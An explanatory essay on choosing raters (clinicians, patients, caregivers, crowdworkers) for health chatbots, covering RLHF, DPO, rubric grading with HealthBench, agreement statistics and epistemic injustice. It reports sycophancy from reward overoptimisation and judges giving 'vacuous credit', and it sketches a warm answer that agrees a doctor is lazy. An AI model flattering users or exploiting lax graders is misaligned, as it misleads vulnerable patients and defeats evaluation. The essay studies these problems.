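# Who should judge AI answers meant for vulnerable patients: clinicians, patients, caregivers or crowdworkers

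## How ratings become a health chatbot's behaviour, and who gives them

A health chatbot is a language model that answers people's questions about illness, treatment and distress. A language model first learns to continue text, which alone does not make it good at answering a frightened person. Developers therefore train it further using raters, people who compare or score its answers, and this training pushes the model towards the kind of answer the raters preferred. Developers also use raters to test the finished system. A rater may be a clinician, a patient, a relative who looks after a patient, or someone who rates answers for pay through an online platform, and somebody has to decide which of them to ask. Their judgments can affect many people. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that more than one in eight US adolescents and young adults, and nearly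 a quarter of US adults, use language models for mental health support.

A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes tells a chatbot that her doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know. Her message comes from UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a guide to a set of test conversations for health models. Suppose she also said, in a line that is not in the original, that the doctor barely looked at her and that she thinks he is giving up on her tablets out of laziness.

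One possible answer is warm. It says that her fear makes complete sense, that she knows her own body best, that the doctor has plainly not listened, and that she is right to wait until she feels ready. A cooler answer says that doctors usually turn to insulin when tablets no longer do enough, and that waiting means more months of high blood sugar. It explains that low blood sugar has warning signs, such as shaking and sweating, and that sugar treats it quickly. It also says that nothing she describes shows that the doctor is lazy, but it doesn't mention needles. The woman, her diabetes nurse, her husband and a stranger on a rating platform might well choose different answers.

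### From a choice to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps in the method, known as RLHF. Developers first train a model to answer questions. Then they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn high rewards.

Preference data is a collection of comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to one message, a rater picks the better one, and the record keeps the message, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Some interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. A nurse who rejects a warm answer because it could put someone in hospital then counts as much as a rater who chose it because it was slightly nicer to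 read.

The reward model takes a message and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward *r*. The usual formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, links rewards to choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of P for each chosen answer over the rejected one. If 70 of 100 raters pick the warm answer to the woman's message, the best-fitting reward for that answer is higher than the other's by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If only 30 pick it, its reward is lower by the same amount.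 The difference doesn't show who voted or why, and if two groups of raters are pooled, it also depends on how many raters are in each group.

In the third step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, whose strength developers set with a parameter β, holds the model near its starting point. Lambert derives the exact solution to this trade-off:

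new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the model was at first equally likely to give the woman either answer, and 70% of raters preferred the warm one. With β at 1, the formula gives new odds of 7 to 3, the same as the vote. With β at 0.1, it gives (7/3)^10 to 1, or roughly 4,800 to 1. Those odds are unlikely in a product, because real training stops short of the exact solution and a reward model's score for one message is affected by ratings of others. Still, a weak penalty can turn a modest majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour, with almost no influence from the 30% who preferred the other answer.

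Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that depends only on the message. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore put this expression into that formula and train the chatbot itself on the pairs, widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers relative to the starting model. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further.

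Either way, the training target is a stand-in for what developers want, and heavy optimisation exposes the differences between the two. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. The signs he lists in early chat models include over-apologising and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted.

Most raters have been contractors. OpenAI hired about 40 through Upwork and Scale AI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that set the pattern, and gave them a screening test and detailed instructions for each task. Today specialist vendors supply much of the labour. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while the same judgment from a strong language model costs less than a cent. This price difference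 explains why LLM judges, language models that rate answers in place of people, have spread. As a rule of thumb, he says, human data has high noise and low bias and synthetic data has the reverse, so a machine's errors are harder to average out.

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the people whose preferences guided the training did not rank the model's answers themselves. The researchers surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder within the past two years, including about what they valued in therapy. They built patient profiles from the replies and kept 150, using 100 for training. A small open model then wrote five answers to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums, and GPT-5, playing 50 of the profiles in turn, ranked the five on each criterion.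 Ranks were converted to scores from 10 to −10, and the best and worst answers became a training pair. The training used reward models for the separate criteria and a variant of DPO that balances several aims. The researchers added safety as a clinical requirement; it was not among the preferences the survey participants ranked.

### Raters who write criteria

Raters can also write a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. An LLM judge then marks each answer against it.

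According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped define HealthBench's criteria, write its rubrics and check its automated grading against human judgment. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct criteria.

A rubric for the insulin message might give 5 points for explaining why insulin is the usual next step, 4 for the signs of low blood sugar and what to do about them, and 2 for acknowledging the fear of needles, with 2 points off for accepting the charge of laziness. The warm answer earns 2 points and loses 2, so it scores 0 out of 11, while the cooler one scores 9. If another author drops the penalty and gives 3 points for the reason, 2 for low blood sugar and 5 for the fear, both answers score 5 out of 10. The judge has applied both rubrics faithfully, so the difference in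 results comes entirely from whoever chose the items and weights.

Rubrics were first used to test models and later to train them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used them directly as the reward in medicine and science, with 7 to 20 items per question, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Language models wrote the items from reference answers because rubrics by human annotators were scarce. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a generator retrieves similar medical cases and drafts criteria for the current one, some adding credit and others penalising unsafe or misleading content. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses physician-validated rubrics for single conversations into general criteria, then selects those relevant to a new question. Physicians' judgment still influences the score, but only through several intermediate steps.

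*MetaRubric* (2026) also describes a failure called "vacuous credit", in which judges give a high mark on a criterion when the answer lacks the information or action the criterion requires. For example, an answer that only says to watch for low blood sugar could earn the points meant for explaining the signs. A model trained on those marks would learn to give the instruction without the explanation.

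Experts also define what counts as a good response in commercial systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour dropped by 65 to 80%. How much this drop benefits patients depends on how well the desired behaviour was chosen.

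### Vulnerable users of patient-facing systems

A system is patient-facing when its answers reach the patient, or someone acting for the patient, without a clinician reading them first. A user is vulnerable when their situation makes a bad answer more likely to hurt them or harder for them to notice.

Illness can make a person vulnerable, since a sick body has less margin for a wrong dose or a lost week. So can distress: someone in panic or despair may need comfort before anything else, and may have little attention left for a caveat. People with low health literacy have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. A person with impaired capacity, as in dementia, delirium or acute psychosis, may be unable to take in the facts that a decision needs, hold on to them or weigh them. Patients may also depend on a relative who manages their medicines, or on the chatbot because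 no clinician is within reach. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, point to users without money, insurance or care nearby, for whom a cheap and anonymous system is unusually approachable. Finally, a person may be unable to check an answer. This often follows from the other conditions, but it can also affect a healthy, calm person who asks about a rare drug interaction.

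These conditions come and go. A cardiologist with chest pain at three in the morning is vulnerable that night, and a woman who has managed her diabetes for thirty years may know more about her insulin than the junior doctor who prescribes it. Whether someone is a patient is therefore a poor guide to how well they can judge an answer. Rating is difficult because a person who cannot check an answer can still sincerely say it was good.

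### The qualities under judgment

"Good" covers at least five things. An answer is accurate if its statements are true, and safe if patients are unlikely to come to harm by following it or by holding back because of it. An accurate answer can still be unsafe if it leaves out an urgent warning. An answer is warm if the reader finds care and respect in it, and clear if the intended reader can understand it and act on it. It fits the patient's aims if it serves what that person wants from treatment, which may be a longer life for one patient and fewer injections for another.

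Warmth should be distinguished from endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's interpretation of events. Chi and colleagues had two LLM judges score 8,930 answers to posts by people venting or seeking advice, and looked for behaviours that occur together. Comforting behaviours formed one cluster and agreement with the user's account formed another, with a correlation of only 0.04 between them. The two answers to the insulin message don't show this distinction because the sympathetic one also agrees with the user. A third answer could take the fear of needles seriously without calling the doctor lazy, but a rater who sees only two answers can't ask for it.

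Some studies ask raters to score different aspects of an answer separately. Jafari and colleagues used eight scales, two for the severity and likelihood of harm and six for quality, including correctness, empathy and relevance. A pairwise comparison requires the rater to combine these judgements into one choice, and the instructions influence how the rater weighs them. OpenAI's 2022 team prioritised helpfulness to the user in training, then asked raters to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

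### What each group can know

A clinician, meaning a licensed health professional, can tell whether insulin is the normal next step for this woman, and can notice a missing warning because they know which warnings an answer should include. But clinicians cannot see who is asking, and the psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed said that age, stage of development and support at home affect whether an answer is appropriate, and that raters can see none of these. One psychiatrist had to imagine a recipient for each answer and suspected that the others were imagining a different person.

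People who have had the condition themselves know what it is like to read such an answer while afraid, and whether its advice is practical on an ordinary working day. Most cannot confirm a medical claim, and they will not notice when an answer leaves out a warning they have never heard of. A patient who rates replies to her own message also knows her history and aims, which no other rater does. But Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a message should also rate the answers, since this may encourage sycophancy.

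A caregiver, meaning a relative or friend who looks after the patient rather than a professional, knows things that don't appear in the chat. The husband may know that his wife skips doses, or that she hid how ill she was last winter. But he does not feel her fear of needles, he may be wrong about what she wants, and the injections would affect his daily life as well as hers. A rating he gives on her behalf is called a proxy rating.

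Crowdworkers, who rate answers for pay through an online platform, usually have neither the patient's condition nor clinical training. They can judge whether an outsider would understand an answer and whether it follows the written rules, and they can compare it with the many others they have seen. Lambert asks whether workers who are given instructions follow them or apply their own values, which nobody can tell from the ratings alone.

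The groups overlap. Of the 335 people in the survey by Beikzadeh and colleagues, 211 came through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, but they took part because of a recent disorder and so count as patients. A nurse with depression has both a clinician's and a patient's knowledge. No rater can see, when rating an answer, whether the woman started insulin or how she was a year later.

### Measuring agreement

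Much of the research comparing raters used answers from GPT-4-generation models, and current models are much better. The research is still useful for understanding how raters differ, but it is of little use for judging how good today's answers are. Readers need to know a few statistics for inter-rater agreement, which is the extent to which raters give the same answer the same mark.

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters choose the same answer. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This is less impressive than it may seem, because two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time.

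Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe. Both say safe on 75 and both say unsafe on 5. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater saying unsafe on 10 of them. Raw agreement is 80%. Each rater said safe 85 times, so by chance they would both say safe on 0.85 × 0.85 of the answers and both say unsafe on 0.15 × 0.15, which adds up to 74.5%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), about 0.22. This low figure reflects real disagreement about which answers are unsafe, since the raters agreed on only 5 of the 25 that at least one of them flagged. If the safe and unsafe answers had been evenly balanced, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

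Kappa is unstable when the behaviour being rated is rare, as unsafe answers often are. Chi and colleagues recorded whether a behaviour occurred separately from how severe it was, partly because weighted kappa, the version for graded marks, has this problem. In an extreme case, from the psychotherapy study by Beikzadeh and colleagues, the LLM judge matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference in 70.3% of the cases without a tie, but kappa was zero because the judge had picked the same model every time, which made chance agreement 70.3% as well.

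For marks on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in the marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or error. An ICC of 0.30 means that share is 30%. By the convention that Jafari and colleagues follow, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. Averaging marks from several raters raises the ICC. If a single rater's ICC is 0.30, the mean of three raters has an ICC of about 0.56, so readers need to check whether a paper reports the figure for a single rater or for the average.

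Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance, and it copes with any number of raters and with missing marks:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha, like kappa, is about 0.22 for the hundred answers above. The usual advice is to draw no conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. Alpha can also fall below zero, as it did on four of the eight scales when Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers, though only slightly on three of them. A negative alpha doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, although both are consistent and hold different standards. High agreement can also mislead, because two raters who overlook the same problem will agree about an answer that harms someone.

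## The case for clinicians

One argument for clinicians is that they can catch mistakes most other raters would miss. A false statement in confident medical prose looks much like a true one, and readers who don't know a warning is needed won't notice that it's missing. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google and had a language model grade the AI summaries above the search results against criteria written by physicians. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers the key steps, caveats and warning signs that physicians expect. Where the criteria named a false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. The researchers lacked clinical training and did not grade the medical content themselves. They also had no lay raters, so the study doesn't measure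 how many of the gaps a patient would have noticed.

Clinicians have also seen how cases turn out. Suppose an answer advises a patient who missed a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to double the next one. A lay rater may find this sensible because it makes up for the missed dose, but a doctor who has treated a patient bleeding from too much warfarin will not. However, doctors see the patients who seek care and hear less about those who wait at home and recover, so their judgment may lean towards caution.

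Another argument for clinicians is that they are accountable for harm. They owe their patients a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and may face a complaint, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence if they fall short. Spring Health, a mental health company, launched VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. In the company's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation*, its president, Adam Chekroud, argues that clinicians are "held to clear standards designed to prevent harm" and that AI in the same situations should meet similarly rigorous expectations. The argument from accountability is strongest when the clinician is treating the person. A physician who rates answers for a developer has no relationship with the people who later use the chatbot, and often nobody outside the company knows who gave which rating.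 Such physicians are used to answering for their decisions, but a patient harmed by the chatbot can't hold any of them to account for a rating.

Written criteria partly fill that gap. If a physician only picks the cooler answer to the woman with diabetes, nobody can tell whether they preferred its advice on low blood sugar or disliked the other answer's warm prose. A criterion records the reason, so another physician, a patient or a regulator can dispute it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) credits rubrics with this openness but warns that wording such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" still leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate.

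Some evidence suggests that experts write better criteria than models do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of the field, cites a benchmark on which judges became about 27% more accurate when expert criteria replaced model-written ones. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model scored 22.9 on one HealthBench measure when trained with rubrics that physicians had revised, compared with 21.2 when trained with the automatic drafts. The gain is small, and because HealthBench's criteria also come from physicians, it mostly means that physicians' edits brought the model closer to what other physicians want.

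### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, the source of the insulin message, is the most complete working example of this approach. OpenAI released it in May 2025 with a paper by Arora and colleagues. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, about ten per conversation. Many criteria apply to only one conversation, while 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many.

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. According to Agnoli and colleagues, about 70% of those in their sample had positive points, for something the answer should contain, such as a statement that antibiotics do not treat viral infections (7 points). The others take points off, and advising the double dose of warfarin costs 8. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 in the original version, takes one criterion at a time and gives no partial credit. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*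 (2026) describes the calculation, which amounts to:

score = (points of all criteria met) / (all positive points available)

An answer can score below zero because met criteria with negative points count in the numerator. Suppose the rubric for the missed warfarin dose had two positive criteria, worth 6 and 4 points, and the 8-point penalty. An answer that earned the 4 points but also advised the double dose would score (4 − 8)/10, or −40%. The model's overall result is the average over conversations, so each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. Digital Health Insights reports a score of 77% for an answer about an unresponsive neighbour that began with clear advice to call emergency services and explained how to describe the situation to them.

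The score is only as good as the judge's reading of the criteria, so OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' own, using a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", precision P is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician shares, and recall R is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always chose "met" would agree with them on 77% of marks but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, they got 0.707 for the model against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against one another.

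So the model can stand in for one physician about as well as a second physician can. However, the check includes physicians' marks for only the 34 consensus criteria, and a judge that applies those correctly may still misread a criterion about a particular drug in a particular conversation.

Physicians' own answers do surprisingly badly on these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in the original HealthBench study, answers physicians wrote without AI scored lowest. Physicians could improve the 2024 models' answers by editing them, but not the 2025 models' answers. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians' questions rather than patients'. At least three physicians reviewed each of its 525 cases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Physicians with unlimited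 time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The article also notes that OpenAI tested its own models on a benchmark it had built.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, shows the same pattern. Physicians answered 285 cases, each with 30 expert-written criteria, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria. Eleven leading models met between 40% and 52% on the full benchmark, but a language model marked those answers, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

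None of this disqualifies clinicians as judges. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and physicians who draw up a rubric with time and guidelines at hand will think of more than a doctor typing a reply. But a long rubric rewards answers that cover more than most doctors would attempt with a patient in front of them. The woman with diabetes might do better with four points she can take in than with ten. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the length of an answer can also affect automated marking, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

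### Clinicians' work for the laboratories

OpenAI's October 2025 work on distressed users gave clinicians more varied jobs. The 170-odd experts were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI says each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models and giving general guidance. OpenAI also has outside experts review its detailed guides to what the model should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations.

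OpenAI estimates that, in real use, the updated GPT-5 departed from those guides 65% less often than the August 2025 version in conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, 65% less often in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less often in those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians also judged more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired answers about severe mental health symptoms than with the older GPT-4o, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant. The two sets of results use different baselines and conversations, so the gap between them isn't a contradiction. The clinicians' results are better evidence that professionals would notice the improvement, although OpenAI selected the conversations.

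The experts OpenAI asked agreed on whether an answer was desirable for 71 to 77% of answers. If they had found half the answers desirable, those figures would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. That is enough agreement to train on, but for roughly one answer in four, the judgment depended on which expert was asked.

Since then OpenAI has described a growing role for clinicians. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) called the company's method "physician-led" and reported that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times. In June, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 700,000 reviewed answers and said that OpenAI turns the feedback into rubrics and other evaluation criteria. For the June post, a panel of physicians also compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get, with answers that other physicians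 had written without AI. The panel rated the model higher on every criterion, including communication, and found that it missed warning signs less often than the physicians who wrote the other answers.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) mentions "dedicated training" for health and says that hundreds of physicians help develop test scenarios and rubrics. The post does not explain how much the physicians' marks affect the reward during training, as opposed to the tests afterwards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) is more specific about how clinicians contribute when users may be suicidal or violent. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a short note about earlier warning signs and how long it should consider that note. The company also worked with mental health experts to update its training.

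Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that over 1,000 physicians helped curate training data to make the model's health answers more factual and comprehensive.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes a different mix for conversations about suicide and self-harm, with clinicians as one group of contributors among several. It bases the training reward on preference data collected from "real people" and on data generated from its own ideas about Claude's character, while in-house experts advise on what the model should do. It has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience.

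### How much physicians disagree, and why

If physicians set the standard, it matters whether they agree with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, which OpenAI had used to check its LLM judge. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94% of the cases were graded by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36.

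One explanation would be that some physicians are strict and others lenient. To test it, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model in which each mark, 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", is a sum of four parts:

mark = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

They then calculated how much each part contributed to the variance of the marks, or how widely the marks spread around their average. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average finds criteria met about 7 percentage points more often. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case.

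Borgohain and Mariathas interpret that remainder as inconsistency in judgment, partly due to how a particular physician reacts to a particular case and partly due to chance. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, because their model has no separate term for the answer under review. The remainder therefore also includes cases where both physicians agreed that an answer was good or bad. When two graders split on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is about 0.11 (half of 0.225), or some 60% of the total. Disagreement over particular cases is still far larger than any general difference in strictness.

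The researchers tested several other explanations, but these accounted for little of the disagreement. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two specialties differed reliably. Physicians who seemed to be marking within their own specialty agreed no more than others, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each physician received.

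Missing information predicted disagreement better. A separate group of physicians had labelled the conversations in 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the message was clear but the medicine itself was unsettled. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. The odds of disagreement in those cases were 2.55 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty (28 to 72, against 13.2 to 86.8).

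Real medical ambiguity made no difference to how often physicians disagreed, perhaps because physicians who don't know the right treatment can still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Consistent with this, criteria about hedging, or expressing uncertainty, had the lowest disagreement rate of HealthBench's seven themes, at 19.2%.

The insulin message shows how missing facts can lead raters to disagree. It doesn't include the woman's blood sugar results, the tablets she takes or whether she lives alone. A physician who imagines her alone at night may give a lower score to an answer with little about low blood sugar than one who imagines a husband beside her, even if both apply the same medical standard.

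This is an argument against developers trying to improve ratings simply by recruiting a larger pool of physicians. If each case still goes to two of them, they will disagree about as often as before, and screening out strict or lenient graders will hardly change that. Assigning more physicians to each case would help, because an average of five marks is steadier than a single mark, and a 4–1 vote is more informative than a tie. But when a case lacks information about the patient, the extra votes mostly give a more precise average of what physicians guessed.

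Fuller cases would leave graders less to guess. If every case with missing or ambiguous information had the 13.2% disagreement rate of the clear ones, disagreement across the 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. That is the largest drop to expect, since it assumes that the gaps cause all of the difference and that a writer could fill them. The uncertainty labels also explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so they are poor predictors of which cases will divide graders. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, which can't be measured in HealthBench because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

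Fuller cases also have a drawback, because real users leave things out and a good chatbot has to notice and ask. The HealthBench theme that tests for this, "context seeking", had the highest disagreement rate of any theme, at 30.0%. If developers completed every message, raters would agree more, but the test would no longer cover one of the main difficulties of the job. Developers could instead show the background only to the raters and give the model just the original message, or have physicians write down which question the model should ask.

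### Communication as a clinical skill

Physicians' criteria in HealthBench go well beyond medical facts. Communication quality is one of its five scoring categories, alongside accuracy, completeness, context awareness and instruction following. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the consensus criteria, and by majority vote the models classed about 70% as normative, meaning that they call for a judgment about what is appropriate rather than a check of fact or procedure. The models agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough. Medical training qualifies physicians to judge whether a dose is right, but it doesn't obviously qualify them to judge whether a paragraph is clear to someone who left school at sixteen, or kind to someone who is frightened.

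Those who favour clinicians reply that communication about illness is part of clinical work. In its January post, OpenAI credits its physicians with shaping how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician, and how it can be clear without oversimplifying. Both depend on medical knowledge. "See your doctor soon" may sound pleasant but is dangerous advice if the symptoms call for an ambulance. Only someone who knows which details matter can tell a helpful simplification from a harmful one. Clinicians also explain things to worried people every day, and see some of them come back having misunderstood.

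The reply is convincing on urgency, certainty and what an answer can safely leave out, but much weaker on clarity and warmth, which depend on the reader. A physician can predict whether the woman with diabetes would understand an explanation of insulin, but a developer could also find out by asking her or someone like her. OpenAI did listen to early users about the design of its health product. It found that over 70% of their health conversations took place outside the separate section it had built, and made the connected records available throughout ChatGPT. But it names only physicians as contributors to the rubrics that define a strong answer. Patients and clinicians have sometimes ranked the same answers in opposite orders for empathy, so a communication score set entirely by physicians may reward a manner that patients would not choose.

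## The case for patients

Patients bear the consequences of acting on a chatbot's answer. If a woman with diabetes delays insulin because an answer frightened her, she risks damage to her eyes and kidneys, a risk the physician who scored the answer doesn't share. The case for patients as raters starts from the principle that the people who bear the risk should help decide what a good answer looks like. That is a reason to include patients, but it doesn't show that they judge answers well. The argument that they do rests on things about an answer that only the patient can report.

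After reading an explanation of low blood sugar, the woman can say what she took it to mean. If she now believes she should skip her insulin whenever she feels worried, the explanation failed, however clear it looked. She also knows whether the answer made her feel stupid, and what she wants from treatment. If she drives a delivery van and mainly fears low blood sugar at the wheel, an answer that recommends insulin for the years it may add to her life misses her concern, and no physician could tell that from her original message.

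Doctors guess at patients' aims and can get them wrong. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, a 2012 *BMJ* article, Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argue that a doctor can identify the disease correctly and still misdiagnose what the patient wants, and neither of them may notice. In one of their examples, doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. A physician who writes a rubric for strangers makes the same kind of guess with less information. Developers can survey patients about their aims, as Beikzadeh and colleagues did, but a survey can't show whether a particular answer served those aims.

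### Why a patient's word counts for less

Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that medicine often discounts what patients say. They open with a 1984 study of 74 office visits. On average, doctors first interrupted after 18 seconds, and only 17 patients got to finish explaining why they had come.

The philosophers Kidd and Carel take their central idea from Miranda Fricker, who defines epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone as a knower. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credit. In healthcare, the prejudice may be that ill people exaggerate or are too anxious to think clearly. Kidd and Carel's earlier article, quoted in *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*, describes a stereotype of patients as "cognitively unreliable, emotionally compromised, or existentially unstable". Hermeneutical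 injustice concerns the shared ideas people use to make sense of their experience. Kidd and Carel think most patients can describe their illness well in their own terms, but those descriptions have little effect on clinical decisions or guidelines, partly because they are hard to turn into numbers.

Prejudice can also exclude people before they have said anything. Drawing on another philosopher, Christopher Hookway, Kidd and Carel describe cases in which others assume that someone can't tell what is relevant to a discussion. Patients are exposed to this assumption because they usually lack medical training, and because what troubles them most, such as incontinence, may be medically minor. A developer who assumes that only people with medical training can tell what matters in a health answer won't invite patients to rate one.

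Kidd and Carel acknowledge that dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries erode a person's reliability, and that doctors often understand parts of an illness better than the patient does. They also limit their argument to chronic physical illness and leave mental illness for later work. Others have since extended it, and *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* describes the field's central claim as covering patients with mental disorders in particular.

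The concept also requires prejudice. A developer who asks a pharmacist rather than a patient whether a dose of warfarin is safe has a good reason and wrongs nobody. The argument is therefore a reason not to ignore patients altogether, but it doesn't settle whom to believe about a particular answer.

Kidd and Carel's argument suggests that adding patients to the existing pool of raters isn't enough. They object to the "friends and family test" in British healthcare because it reduces the experience of illness to a yes-or-no question. Choosing the better of two answers reduces it in much the same way. They also endorse Gaile Pohlhaus's point that institutions may welcome a person's information while giving them no power to change what the inquiry is about. A patient who marks answers against a rubric written by physicians is in that position. She can say whether an answer mentions the signs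 of low blood sugar, but she can't add a criterion about being spoken to like a child. On this view, patients should help write the criteria and be able to explain their choices in their own words.

### What symptom reports show

In *Symptomatic toxicities experienced during anticancer treatment*, Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues compared patients' and physicians' reports of side effects for 1,090 people in three randomised trials. Physicians failed to report 40.7% to 74.4% of the cases that patients reported, depending on the side effect. Even when patients said they had a side effect "very much", physicians failed to report it in 13% to 50% of cases.

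In *The Missing Patient Voice in Drug-Safety Reporting*, the oncologist Basch (2010) pointed out that the side effects listed on a US drug label come almost entirely from clinicians' impressions. According to Basch, clinicians systematically understate how severe symptoms are, and the symptoms they miss lead to some preventable harm. Basch also noted that official guidance on drug labelling already treats patients' own reports as the standard way to measure symptoms. The gap extends beyond cancer drugs. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a review in which 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from the reports healthcare providers had volunteered.

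Patients underreport problems too. In interviews for *Online monitoring of patient self-reported adverse events in early phase clinical trials*, clinical staff said patients sometimes forget mild symptoms or keep quiet for fear that doctors will stop their treatment. Someone who depends on a chatbot may similarly judge it too leniently for fear of losing it.

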